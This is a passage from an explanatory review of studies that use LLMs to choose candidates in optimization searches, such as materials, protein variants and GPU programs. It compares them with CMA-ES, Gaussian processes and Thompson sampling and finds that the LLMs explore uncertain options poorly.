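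In a hybrid called Centaur, CMA-ES proposes each point, the LLM may replace it, and CMA-ES learns from the result. Centaur beat the plain LLM on the problems that needed exploration, 67–33 on the physical systems and 38–10 on the functions of five variables. These results suggest leaving exploration to conventional software and using the LLM where its knowledge helps. On GPU programs with unusual input sizes, where an LLM's knowledge is limited, the conventional search tool TVM MetaSchedule beat the LLM agent on about 70% of tasks.

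In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) tried to describe an LLM's choices with a UCB score. Each of five open-weight LLMs picked materials to test, one at a time, from lists of 81 to 921 candidates until it found the best. For comparison, a Gaussian process predicted each material's value and uncertainty, and a standard rule called expected improvement picked the next test. The table shows the average number of tests that Gemma 4 31B, one of the stronger LLMs, needed when it saw the whole list.

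| Task | Random choice | Gaussian process | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magneto-optical effect) | 462 | 8 | 31 |
| Coercivity (resistance to demagnetisation) | 448 | 92 | 210 |
| Strength of steel | 159 | 43 | 44 |
| Electrostrain (deformation in an electric field) | 40 | 18 | 14 |

For each of Gemma's choices on the steel task, Demir and colleagues looked for the β that brought the chosen steel closest to having the highest value of

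predicted value + √β × uncertainty.

A large β means the choice favours uncertain candidates. The fitted β was fairly stable for the Gaussian process with expected improvement. For Gemma, it fluctuated widely and was closer to the values for random choices. Gemma still needed far fewer tests than random selection, so its choices contained useful information, but they didn't follow a steady trade-off between value and uncertainty.

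Some of the fluctuation may come from how the LLMs read the list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never chose a steel listed after the first hundred, even though the order was random. The LLMs also answered without writing out reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would make them explore more systematically.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets of options such as protein variants and reaction conditions. In each search, the LLMs chose batches of experiments over ten rounds. A statistical model estimated the value and uncertainty of every option, and the paper used these estimates to measure how strongly each method favoured uncertain options.

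The LLMs chose less uncertain candidates than the statistical methods that used predictions, including a purely greedy one. Reasoning did not help, although the LLMs mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. How strongly they intended to explore was unrelated to how new or rare their chosen candidates were. Explicitly telling them to explore did not change any measure of exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the LLMs try to explore but can't tell which candidates would be informative, and that they stay close to the examples in their prompt.

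Results from two changes to the set-up supported this. Giving the LLM a tool that reported the statistical model's uncertainty moved its choices about halfway towards those of the methods that use uncertainty. Also removing the list of past results, so that the LLM could learn from the data only through the tool, brought its preference for uncertain candidates to about the level of Thompson sampling. But this second change had mixed effects on the quality of the results, and with seven datasets the researchers could not establish whether it helped. No set-up beat the best statistical method on average.

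POLCA already divides the work similarly. Software selects the candidates, and the LLM optimiser receives their transcripts and a summary instead of the full history. If the LLM's proposals resemble its input as closely as they did in these studies, the choice of which candidates to show it largely determines which solutions the search explores.
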